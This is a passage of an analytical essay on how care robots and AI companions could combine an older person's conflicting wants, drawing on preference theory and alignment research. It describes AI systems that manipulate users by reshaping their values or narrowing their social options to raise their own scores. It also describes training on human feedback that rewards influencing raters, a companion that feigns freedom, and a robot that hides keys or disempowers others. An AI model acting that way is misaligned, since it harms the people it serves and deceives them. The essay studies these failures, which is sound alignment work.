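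Shi cites interviews in which older people say they turned to AI because nobody was available or because they didn't want to burden anyone. Shi doesn't test whether their friendships suffered, and calls for studies over months and years. The trials so far give Shi's argument little support. People who chatted with an AI companion for three weeks wanted more human contact, and a month with a relationship-seeking model made no clear difference to social health. Zhang and colleagues' survey fits the argument better but can't establish what caused what. None of these studies focused on isolated older people, who are Shi's main case and have the fewest chances to keep up their social skills.

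Even if Shi is right, taking the companion away could do more harm than leaving it. People often turn to a companion at night, or when they feel they have already asked too much of their family. If it suggests that they ring a friend, they may feel rejected, because they are talking to it for lack of a friend to ring. Any deliberate limits of the kind Shi favours would have to deal with this.

### When the AI can change what a person values

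Shi's worry becomes more precise once a designer stops treating a person's values as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the standard model of decision-making, in which each action changes the state of the world and a reward function scores the result. The paper lets actions also change the reward function, because that function represents what a person wants, believes and feels at the time. The same result can then score differently from one month to the next, and a system may score higher by changing the person than by serving her.

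In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing people's worries about their health works better than urging them to eat well. So it talks her out of her worries and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

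Ruth's afternoons can illustrate the same problem with numbers. At first, she values an afternoon with friends at 10 and an afternoon with her companion at 4. Her robot can follow one of two policies. Under the companion policy, it fills every afternoon with the companion, and she gradually comes to value friends at 3 and the companion at 9. Under the friends policy, it gets her to her friends on half her afternoons and leaves the rest empty, which she values at 0. Her values don't change under this policy.

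| Policy | Average score per afternoon by her starting values | Average score per afternoon by the values it leaves her with |
|---|---|---|
| Companion every afternoon | 4 | 9 |
| Friends on half her afternoons | (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 | 5 |

The companion's score rises from 4 to 9 because Ruth has changed, not because it has become better company. The friends policy wins by 5 to 4 under her starting values. Under her altered values, an afternoon with friends is worth only 3, so the friends policy would score 1.5 and lose heavily. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, which means that no policy is best by every set of values the person might come to have, so someone has to decide which set to use.

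A designer could try to avoid that decision by scoring each afternoon by what Ruth values that day, but this can lead the system to change her values. For simplicity, suppose they change all at once after 100 afternoons with the companion. Until then, the companion policy earns 4 points an afternoon against 5, so it falls 100 points behind. It then catches up by 4 points an afternoon and draws level after 125 afternoons in total. A system that plans further ahead than that will choose to change her. Carroll and colleagues prove, for simple cases with two possible sets of values, that a system scoring each moment by the person's values at that moment will change her if doing so leads to a high enough average score in the long run and the system plans far enough ahead.

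Making the AI plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but later loses the user's trust, so only a system that plans ahead has an incentive to avoid it. Likewise, a companion that considered only this evening would have no incentive to make sure Ruth is fit for lunch tomorrow.

The robot could also take Ruth to her friends on half her afternoons and offer her the companion on the others. This would score 7 by her starting values, as long as half as much time with the companion didn't change them. No trial has yet shown how much time with a companion is too much. If the robot judges by her final values, it would still prefer to give her the companion every afternoon, because that scores 9 and splitting the afternoons scores 7.

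### Which Ruth should judge?

The Ruth of today has a clear advantage as a judge because the companion has not yet influenced her. If the robot is judged by her starting values, it gains nothing by making her easier to please. But people have good reasons to change their minds. Ruth might fall out with her friends in the spring, or grow to prefer quiet afternoons, and a robot that still followed her January values would keep sending her out. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

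An objective based on earlier values can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike a poet's life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

The later Ruth has to live with the result, and she may know things that her earlier self did not. Someone who resented her physiotherapy may be grateful for it a year later, which is some evidence that it was worth doing. But if the later self decides, a system can score well by changing the person so that she approves of it. A robot that cut Ruth off from her friends and left her content would score 9. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback comes close to this standard, because raters judge a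 reply after it has already affected them.

The scores alone can't distinguish a good change from a bad one. Suppose Ruth were a compulsive gambler who valued an afternoon at the betting shop at 10 and one in her garden at 4. A programme that left her valuing them at 3 and 9 would look like a successful treatment, though the numbers are the same as in the earlier case. The cases differ in what she has lost and how it happened, and the table records neither.

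A third possibility is to follow the values that Ruth would endorse after informed and unhurried thought. This fits Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who has a strong craving but rejects it when he thinks about it. It also leads to sensible results in both of Ruth's cases. If she were a gambler, she would probably welcome the change. In her actual situation, if she were shown both futures in January, she might well say that she doesn't want to become someone who is content without her friends.

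But a robot can only ask the real Ruth, not an ideally thoughtful version of her, and her answer may depend on when it asks. After a year of the companion policy, her values would be 3 and 9, and on calm reflection she might approve of them. Carroll and colleagues also point out that choosing which set of values is correct is a moral decision, which the designer has to make before starting the mathematics.

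This is a version of an older problem about adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the options they have. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If Ruth's friends stop ringing because she never comes, she may decide she never cared much for their gossip, and further thought may not change her mind. Shi draws the strong conclusion that preferences formed when people have few alternatives can't count as freely chosen.

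Taken literally, that would allow designers to set aside the wishes of almost anyone who is old or ill, since age and illness take options away from everyone. It would also discredit some of the best ways of coping with loss. Ruth may have come to love her garden after giving up hill walking at 75, and that love deserves no less respect because she can no longer manage the hills. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference helps to show which ones are.

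A better test is to ask what took the alternatives away. Old age kept Ruth from the hills, and her robot gained nothing from that. Under the companion policy, however, the robot filled the afternoons when she might have seen her friends, then scored higher because she had stopped missing them. An objective should not reward a system for a preference the system created by narrowing someone's options. Ruth could still come to prefer the companion for her own reasons. Someone could check by arranging lifts to her friends for a few weeks and then asking her again. If she still preferred the companion, there would be little reason to overrule her.

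Carroll and colleagues suggest a more cautious rule that avoids choosing which set of values to judge by. The system may follow a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of values the person might come to have. The result depends on how Ruth would live without the robot. If she would otherwise spend every afternoon alone, at a score of 0, both policies pass and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. If she would otherwise see her friends on 45% of her afternoons, that life scores 4.5 by her starting values, so the friends policy passes with 5 and the companion policy fails with 4.

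In some of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only option that satisfies the rule, so a designer who adopted it might be able to build very little. For Ruth, though, the rule gives a reasonable answer. Spending every afternoon with a companion would be an improvement if she had nobody to visit, but a loss, by her current values, if she would otherwise be seeing her friends.

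## When can conflicting wants be combined in one objective?

Even if Ruth's values never changed, her robot would still need a way to combine them. The conflict between her freedom and her safety doesn't by itself make her wants incoherent. Someone who wants a cheap, central flat has to give something up, but she can still say which available flat she likes best.

### What a utility function requires

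A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over risky options fit such a function if those preferences meet four conditions. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies these conditions to AI systems that serve several aims at once.

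| Condition | What it means for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. |
| Transitivity | If she likes a walk at least as much as a film, and a film at least as much as a nap, she likes a walk at least as much as a nap. |
| Continuity | If she prefers the walk to the film and the film to the nap, some gamble between walk and nap is better than a certain film, and some other gamble is worse. |
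| Independence | If she prefers the walk to the film, she also prefers "a walk if the bus is late, otherwise lunch" to "a film if the bus is late, otherwise lunch". |

Ruth's utilities come from her attitude to gambles. Suppose she prefers walking with the robot to walking alone, and walking alone to staying in. We can set the utility of the accompanied walk at 1 and of staying in at 0. If she is indifferent between walking alone and a gamble with a 60% chance of the accompanied walk and a 40% chance of staying in, then walking alone has a utility of 0.6. She would therefore rather walk alone than take an even chance of the accompanied walk or staying in, which has a utility of only 0.5.

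Ruth can still regret what she gives up when all four conditions are met. A trade-off between freedom and safety can meet them as long as she has a settled view of how much of one makes up for a loss of the other.

### Combining freedom and safety

A designer usually starts from separate measures of freedom and safety and has to find a formula that combines them. Suppose the robot scores Ruth's options for the morning from 0 to 10.

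| Option | Freedom | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth goes out alone | 10 | 2 |
| The robot accompanies her | 5 | 5 |
| The robot keeps her in | 1 | 10 |

The commonest formula is a weighted sum, like the reward for the dressing robot. If freedom has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

- going alone: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w
- accompaniment: 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5
- staying in: w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w

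Going alone and staying in tie when w is 8/17, or about 0.47, where each scores about 5.76. Going alone scores more than that when w is higher, and staying in does when w is lower, so one of them always beats accompaniment, which scores 5 whatever the weights. A developer who tried every weight would see the robot either let the person go alone or keep them in, but never accompany them. Yet many families would choose accompaniment, and neither extreme beats it on both counts.

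Multiplying the scores gives 20 for going alone, 25 for accompaniment and 10 for staying in, so accompaniment ranks highest. A product favours balanced options because a low score on either measure lowers the result.

But a coin toss between the two extremes averages 5.5 for freedom and 6 for safety, which is better than accompaniment on both. This advantage matters if the scores measure something that adds up over time. For example, if safety stands for the expected number of injuries in a winter, the average matters, and Ruth might do better to go out alone on half the mornings and stay in on the rest. The advantage matters much less if the scores are rough ratings from a questionnaire. Ruth also still gets one extreme or the other on any single morning, and she may care about that more than about the average.

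The coin toss also shows a drawback of multiplying. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining preferences, which Pitis applies to one person's competing interests as well as to groups. Suppose the overall preferences and those based on each separate aim all meet the four conditions. Suppose also that two options rank equally overall whenever they rank equally on every separate aim. Then the overall utility must be a weighted sum of the separate utilities, plus a constant.

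Multiplying the scores has to break one of these requirements. If the robot multiplies the scores for each outcome and then averages, the coin toss is worth (20 + 10) / 2 = 15. The robot then chooses accompaniment over the coin toss, although the coin toss has the higher expected score for both freedom and safety. If the robot averages first and then multiplies, the coin toss is worth 5.5 × 6 = 33, which is more than either of its results. That breaks independence, because someone who prefers going alone to staying in shouldn't prefer a coin toss between them to going alone.

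This doesn't make it irrational to want company on the ice. The designer can turn the product into a sum by taking logarithms of the scores first. On that scale, a rise in freedom from 1 to 2 matters as much as a rise from 5 to 10, and accompaniment has the highest equally weighted sum. To find out whether the scale suits Ruth, the designer can ask whether, with safety held constant, she would prefer a certain 5 for freedom or an even chance of 10 or 1. If the original scores are her utilities, she should take the gamble, which averages 5.5. If she prefers the certain 5, the designer needs to rescale the scores before adding them.

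Freedom and safety may also interact. If Ruth enjoys a walk only when she isn't frightened of falling, the value of her freedom depends on her safety, and adding separate scores for freedom and safety won't capture this. A single utility function can still describe what she wants, because it can assign a number to each whole outcome, such as the 1, 0.6 and 0 she gave the three options earlier.

### Priorities, thresholds and weights that change

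A designer who doubts that any amount of safety can make up for lost freedom might give one of the two strict priority, so that the other matters only when options tie on the first. Or she might set a minimum for one and maximize the other, which would lead to a different morning for Ruth.

| Rule | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Freedom has strict priority | Lets her go alone |
| Safety has strict priority | Keeps her in |
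| Safety of at least 4, then as much freedom as possible | Accompanies her |
| Safety of at least 6, then as much freedom as possible | Keeps her in |
| Freedom of at least 4, then as much safety as possible | Accompanies her |

Strict priority is consistent because it ranks all the options without cycles. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* cites a proof by the economist Gérard Debreu that no standard utility function can represent it. A designer could still number three options in order. The problem arises when the scores can vary by any amount, because strict priority then violates continuity.

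Suppose freedom has strict priority over safety, and an accompanied walk scores (5, 5) for freedom and safety. A slightly safer accompanied walk, at (5, 6), is better, and staying in, at (1, 10), is worse. Continuity requires some gamble between the safer walk and staying in to be better than the ordinary accompanied walk. But even a one-in-a-million chance of staying in brings the average for freedom below 5, so every such gamble is worse, which violates continuity. A robot with this objective would accept any danger to Ruth for the smallest gain in her freedom. Sorell and Draper's priority for autonomy isn't strict in this sense, because they let the robot intervene when the harm would be grave.

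Thresholds avoid that extreme, and they can select accompaniment where a weighted sum of the same scores can't. The focus groups wanted something similar for Louis, who falls once a week. They let him adjust his fall alert within limits but not switch it off. However, a threshold can make a tiny difference in one score decisive. With a minimum of 4 for safety, the robot would reject a walk that scored 10 for freedom and 3.9 for safety in favour of one that scored 1 for freedom and 4 for safety.

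The designer also has to decide how to apply a threshold when outcomes are uncertain. The coin toss has an average safety score of 6, so it passes a minimum of 4, but on half the mornings Ruth would be out alone with a score of 2. Requiring every possible outcome to pass is too strict, because any walk could end in a broken hip. A workable rule would have to set a limit on the probability of serious injury, and Sorell and Draper's framework doesn't set one.

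Weights can also change with the circumstances. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated agent to collect rewards, find energy and avoid danger. They first taught it to act on any set of weights for these aims, then trained a separate network to choose the weights at each moment, rewarding the network only for keeping the agent alive. In the survival task, the agent did better with these changing weights than with any of the fixed ones the team tried. For example, it might look for energy at the start and turn to collecting rewards once it could no longer recharge.

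Ruth's robot could similarly give safety more weight on ice than on a dry pavement. But Liu and colleagues had a single higher goal, survival, that determined which weights were best. If Ruth's robot used survival as its higher goal, it might learn to keep her indoors. If it used "a good life for Ruth", the designer would have to specify how freedom and safety contribute to a good life, which is what the weights were supposed to capture.

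### When the aims form a circle

A third aim can create a problem that doesn't arise with two. Suppose Ruth is deciding where to live and cares about freedom, safety and company. She could stay in her flat without a robot (X), stay there with one (Y) or move in with her daughter (Z). Her neighbours look in on her now, but would probably stop if she had a robot.

| Aim | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
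| Freedom | X | Y | Z |
| Safety | Y | Z | X |
| Company | Z | X | Y |

Ruth might compare the options in pairs and choose whichever is better on most criteria. X beats Y on freedom and company, and Y beats Z on freedom and safety. But Z beats X on safety and company, so every option loses to another. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that people who judge by many criteria can be expected to have circular preferences like these. From theory and experiments, May concluded that utility theory can't describe, even approximately, what people prefer in many economic situations.

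No utility function fits these circular preferences, because X would need a higher number than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. A reward model like the one Meta's team used would give all three options the same score if it learned from equal numbers of each of these choices. It would treat Ruth as indifferent, although she has a definite preference between any two of the options.

The usual argument against circular preferences is the money pump. Starting in her flat without a robot, Ruth would pay a little to move to her daughter's, a little more to return to the flat with a robot, and a little more to have the robot taken away. She would end up where she began, with less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such arguments to defend the conditions behind utility theory.

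The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out that the money pump works only if a person is willing to pay for each exchange regardless of earlier ones, and Ruth might well refuse to pay for a third move. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, goes further and argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. But even if Ruth's circular preferences are rational, her robot can't use them to choose among all three homes at once.

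Differences too small to notice can also lead to inconsistent choices. The same encyclopedia entry describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a person with a pain device in his body. Each week, he can turn it up by one of a thousand steps and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. No single step hurts noticeably more than the last, so he keeps accepting, until he is in such pain that he would return all the money to go back to zero. Ruth could end up staying awake too late in the same way. Another five minutes with her companion makes no noticeable difference to her sleep, but she would much rather stop at ten than at one. A companion that asks only about the next five minutes will keep getting a yes, so it should ask her to compare whole evenings.

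### Arrow's theorem within one person

Ruth might hope to avoid the circle by replacing the majority vote with a better procedure. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, for groups of people, every procedure that uses only rankings has some serious defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions, which we can apply to Ruth by treating her aims as the voters:

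- The procedure works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces an overall ranking, never a circle.
- If one option is better than another by every aim, it is better overall.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how each aim ranks those two.
- No single aim always gets its way.

With three or more options, no procedure meets all these conditions. Strict priority for safety, for example, meets all of them except the last.

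The theorem doesn't apply if some combinations of rankings can't occur. Suppose Ruth's three options for the icy morning lie on a line in this order: going alone, being accompanied, staying in. For freedom, the options get worse along the line, and for safety they get better. For company, being accompanied is best, going alone is second because she meets people, and staying in is worst. Each aim has one best option, and the others get worse the further they are from it in either direction. When an odd number of rankings have this shape, majority voting never produces a cycle. Here being accompanied beats going alone on safety and company, and beats staying in on freedom and company.

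But this solution can fail if the robot can also choose by chance. *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* gives examples in which majority voting produces a consistent order until someone adds gambles between the options. In Ruth's case, suppose the company scores are 6 for going alone, 8 for accompaniment and 1 for staying in. A coin toss between going alone and staying in then averages 3.5 for company. The coin toss beats accompaniment on freedom and safety, accompaniment beats going alone on safety and company, and going alone beats the coin toss on freedom and company, so majority voting produces a cycle.

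Another way to avoid the circle is to drop the condition that only the two options being compared matter. A Borda count does this by giving each option points for its place in every ranking. Ruth's three homes each come first once, second once and third once, so they tie, and the count doesn't help her choose.

The result of a Borda count can also depend on options she would never take. If she considers only the flat without a robot (X) and the flat with one (Y), X earns 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points and Y earns 4. If we add two care homes where she knows nobody and would never choose to live, they rank last for freedom and company but between Y and X for safety. X then earns 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 points and Y earns 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, so the flat with the robot wins.

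The most promising solution is to use more information than rankings provide. Suppose Ruth can score each home on each aim, using a common scale from 0 to 10. These scores fit the circular rankings above.

| Home | Freedom | Safety | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: her flat without a robot | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Y: her flat with a robot | 7 | 9 | 3 | 19 |
| Z: her daughter's house | 2 | 6 | 9 | 17 |

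Adding the scores removes the circle, because totals can always be put in order. The flat with a robot wins, mainly because it is much safer than the flat without one. The majority vote ignored the size of that difference. If Ruth can't give scores precise enough to add, she can use grades such as "good" and "poor" and compare the middle grade for each home. The middle numbers in the rows are 5, 7 and 6, which put the homes in the same order as the totals.

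Arrow didn't allow comparisons of how strongly people want things because he believed that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). This objection is weaker within one person. Ruth feels both the loneliness and the fear of falling, so she can often say which troubles her more, though she may not be able to say it precisely. A score of 9 for safety is worth the same as a score of 9 for company only if she has set the scales that way.

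### Rights that belong to different people

Amartya Sen published another well-known impossibility result in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). In his example, there is a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which a prude, a lewd man or nobody will read. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

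Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads a book. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, and the lewd man would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Each man's preference decides the choice about his own reading, so respecting both rights means that the lewd man reads the book. But both men would prefer the prude to read it. If unanimous preferences must also prevail, the ranking is circular, and each option ranks below another.

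Something similar could happen in care. Suppose Ruth and her brother Arthur have one fall alarm between them. Ruth would most like neither of them to wear it, but she would rather wear it herself than have Arthur wear it and set it off by mistake. Arthur would most like Ruth to wear it, but he would rather wear it himself than have nobody wear it. If each may decide what they wear, Ruth will decline the alarm and Arthur will wear it, although both would prefer Ruth to wear it.

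A robot that serves both Ruth and Arthur can't always respect each person's private decisions and do what they both prefer. Here it seems right to let each decide for themselves, because their shared preference depends partly on what each wants for the other. They could also make a bargain that Ruth will wear the alarm on condition that Arthur doesn't.

Sen's result requires at least two people, each with a right to decide some private matter. Ruth's freedom and safety are both wants of one person, so the result doesn't show that they are impossible to combine.

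### When neither option is better

Ruth may compare going out alone with staying in and prefer neither. She might be exactly indifferent, or her preferences might be incomplete. Philosophers distinguish the two with a small-improvement test. Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) describes someone who finds a cup of coffee neither better nor worse than a cup of tea. A slightly more fragrant tea would be better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. If the coffee and the first tea were exactly equal, the more fragrant tea would be better than both. Chang's own explanation is that the coffee and the first tea are "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal.

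For Ruth on her doorstep, gritting the path might be the small improvement that makes going out slightly better. If she still can't say whether she would rather go out or stay in, she wasn't indifferent before, and no single utility function can describe her preferences.

A set of utility functions can represent conflicting wants. The robot counts one option as better than another only if it scores higher on every function in the set. Suppose Ruth's views are consistent with any weight on freedom from 0.4 to 0.6, and grit raises the safety score of going alone from 2 to 2.5.

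| Weight on freedom | Going alone | Going alone with grit | Staying in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 4.6 |

Grit improves the walk under every weight in the range. But staying in is better than walking with or without grit at a weight of 0.4, and worse than both at 0.6, so the robot can't rank staying in against going out across the whole range.

What the robot should do depends on why the gap exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that a person can close in exactly one way, often by learning or thinking more, from gaps she could close in several ways and gaps she can't close at all. If Ruth doesn't know whether the council has gritted the path, the robot can find out. If she could happily settle on either option, the robot can let her try one. If she is torn between things she can't measure on the same scale, asking her more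 questions may only tire her.

Incomplete preferences are also vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose Ruth plans to take the gritted path. The robot offers to keep her in instead, and she accepts because she prefers neither option. It then offers a walk on the path without grit, and she accepts for the same reason. She has now exchanged a safer walk, which she clearly preferred, for a more dangerous one.

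Elliott Thornley replies to this argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). A person with incomplete preferences can follow a simple rule: never choose an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the gritted path, Ruth would refuse the path without grit. She loses nothing and doesn't have to complete her preferences. Critics can object that options she no longer has shouldn't affect what she does next. But people often keep track of what they have turned down, and a robot can easily do the same.

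### Aims that fade at different speeds

Memory also solves a problem with aims that concern different stretches of time. Developers usually give distant rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. With a discount of 0.9 a day, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes tomorrow and 8.1 if it comes the day after.

Pitis gives an example of an agent that chooses each day whether to work or play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later. The agent adds the values of the two aims together.

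| Plan | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + … | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.5 + (0.9 × 3) | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 0.75 + (0.81 × 3) | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again, and it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans. If Ruth's play is an evening with her companion and her work is leg exercises, she would keep planning to start the exercises the next day and never do them.

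The agent's preference changes because it discounts its two aims at different rates. Each day of delay multiplies the weight of play (conversation) by 0.5 and the weight of work (exercise) by 0.9. By today's preferences, exercise should therefore count 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as much relative to conversation tomorrow as it does today. A reward that depends only on the present situation and action doesn't account for the day that has passed, so it uses today's weights again tomorrow.

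Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose the overall preferences must meet the four conditions, be indifferent between options whenever every aim is, give every aim some influence, and rank tomorrow's options today as they will rank them tomorrow. If the aims can have different discounts, no memoryless reward can represent these preferences. Giving every aim the same discount removes the problem, but a designer who imposed one would be overruling how Ruth values the present and the future.

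The repair needs only one extra number for each aim. Each day, the agent multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and that of work by 0.9. On the second day, starting work is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another day of play followed by work is worth (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 2.7) = 2.68. Starting work is worth slightly more, so the agent keeps to its plan.

The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's preferences on the first day determine everything it does afterwards, even if Ruth's have changed since. After ten days, work counts about 357 times as much relative to play as it did on the first day, so the agent will hardly ever play again.

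Pitis therefore suggests letting old weights fade as the agent mixes in current ones. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. If it keeps 90% of the old weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. By the standards of the first day, this scores 3.105 out of a possible 3.2. If it keeps none of the old weights, it plays for five days before settling into the same pattern, and scores 2.635 by those standards. Ruth's companion could likewise remind her of last night's promise to exercise without holding her to it for ever.

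### Wants that rule each other out

A better formula doesn't help when no available option gives a person everything she wants. Ruth wants an hour with nobody minding her, and she also wants the robot to know at once if she falls. An option that scored 10 for both would win under any of the rules above, but no such option exists. A single objective can still rank the available options consistently, but even the best one will leave Ruth without part of what she wanted.

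Sometimes an engineer can add an option that satisfies both wants. A floor sensor that registers only heavy impacts might call for help if Ruth fell, without making her feel observed. No invention could satisfy Sartre's lover, who wants his beloved to be both free to leave and certain to stay.

A designer who misses that difference could make things worse. Suppose the designer trains a companion on a weighted sum of two ratings, one for how certain the user feels that it will stay and one for how freely it seems to have chosen the user. The highest score may go to a companion that often mentions that it could leave but never does. It would appear to satisfy both wants while still having no choice about staying.

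### Should the objective be uncertain?

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people shouldn't have a utility function in the strict sense. His main evidence comes from population ethics, which asks how good it is for different numbers of people to exist at different levels of well-being. Philosophers have found sets of principles that seem hard to reject individually but together rank possible worlds in a cycle, with each world better than the next and the last better than the first. Eckersley proposes that a system should be uncertain about some of these comparisons, rather than abandon one of the principles.

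One way to do this is to leave some pairs of options unranked. Eckersley proves that leaving out a single comparison is never enough to break a circle. In Ruth's choice of home, suppose the robot accepts that X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, and leaves only Z and X open. By transitivity, X is then better than Z, so that comparison isn't open. The robot has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open.

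Another way is to give each comparison a probability. In a circle of n comparisons, any proper ranking must get at least one wrong. The comparisons' probabilities of being wrong therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one comparison must have a probability of 1/n or more of being wrong. For Ruth's three homes, this lower limit is one third. The robot reaches it by treating the rankings for freedom, safety and company as equally likely to be the right overall ranking. Each of the three comparisons, X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, then has a two-thirds probability of being right.

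When a system can't decide which option is best, Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing isn't neutral, because it keeps Ruth in if the door is shut. Looking harder for a better option could be more useful, since the robot might find that the path will be clear by eleven. Eckersley also describes a rule under which a system acts if one option is more likely to be best by a large enough margin, and otherwise asks for supervision.

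Eckersley offers two conjectures as a further reason for uncertainty. The first is that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others who might get in the way. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. On a small scale, a robot that is sure Ruth belongs indoors has a reason to hide her keys. If it were unsure, it would have more reason to leave the decision to her. Eckersley doesn't prove either conjecture, and the second seems to depend on what the system is uncertain about. A robot that can't decide between two objectives may still hide the keys if both favour keeping her in.

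His case is strongest where reasonable principles form a circle. He expects freedom, fairness and other goods to produce more impossibility results like those in population ethics. But Ruth's freedom and safety don't form a circle on their own, and comparing the strengths of her wants removed the circle among her three homes. Her weights may still be vague or unknown, which is a more ordinary reason for a robot to be unsure.

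Uncertainty also makes no difference if the robot only averages over it. Suppose the right weight on freedom is, by the robot's estimate, equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. If it averages the scores, it will behave exactly like a robot that is certain the weight is 0.5, and let Ruth go alone by 6 points to 5.5. To behave differently, it needs another way to respond to a close result, such as asking her. Asking takes a few seconds when Ruth is standing at the door, but if she is unconscious on the kitchen floor, the robot needs an answer that she or someone else has given it in advance.

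## Can an AI learn from behaviour what a conflicted person wants?

A robot that doesn't know how much Ruth values freedom, safety or company can ask her or watch what she does. One method for learning from watching is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system starts with a person's behaviour and searches for a reward function that she seems to be pursuing. It can then adopt that function as its own objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and learning how to behave.

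*Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) describes how a Stanford team used the method to teach a model helicopter to fly stunts. Expert pilots flew the stunts by radio control, and the system inferred a numerical score that captured what they were attempting, then trained itself to score well. This worked because the pilots knew what they were trying to do and were good at it, which made their behaviour easier to interpret than Ruth's evenings.

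### Three explanations of a late night

Suppose Ruth says she wants to be asleep by eleven, but on four nights out of five she talks to her companion until two. Many systems assume that people are "noisily rational", which means that they usually choose what they value more and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Under this assumption, the chance that Ruth stays up is

1 / (1 + e^(−(value of talk − value of sleep) / β)),

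where a larger β means more erratic choices. To fit four nights out of five, the value of talk must exceed that of sleep by about 1.4β. The system concludes that Ruth prefers to talk and that her early nights are mistakes.

At least two other explanations fit the same evenings.

| Explanation | Why she says she wants to sleep | Why she talks until two | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the talk. | She thinks she ought to want an early night. | She enjoys it more than she would enjoy being rested. | Leaving her alone |
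| She prefers sleep but is weak-willed. | She means it. | The conversation is there now, and the rest comes tomorrow. | Making it easier to stop |
| She wants both and has no settled ranking. | Sleep is one of the things she wants. | She is already talking, and nothing tips her towards bed. | Time to think about it, with both options open |

To illustrate the second explanation, suppose the late conversation is worth 6 to Ruth and a rested day is worth 10, and she divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. A day ahead, the conversation counts as 6/2 = 3 and the rested day as 10/3 = 3.3, so she plans to sleep. At eleven that night, the conversation counts as 6 and the rested day as 10/2 = 5, so she stays up. She can do this every night even though she always values the rested day more.

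### Why more watching does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that watching Ruth for longer wouldn't be enough for the robot to learn what she wants. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly those actions.

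They even let the robot know in advance what the person would do in every possible situation. It still can't rule out any of these accounts of Ruth:

- She wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
- She wants to do whatever she is doing at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always fails.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out these absurd accounts by preferring simpler ones, as scientists usually do with absurd theories. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce all of Ruth's behaviour, and the three absurd ones need only a line or two more. A realistic explanation must also specify how strongly each temptation pulls her, what she forgets and when she misjudges, so it is probably longer. Reversing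 both the wants and the planner in a realistic explanation also gives one with the opposite wants that is about as simple.

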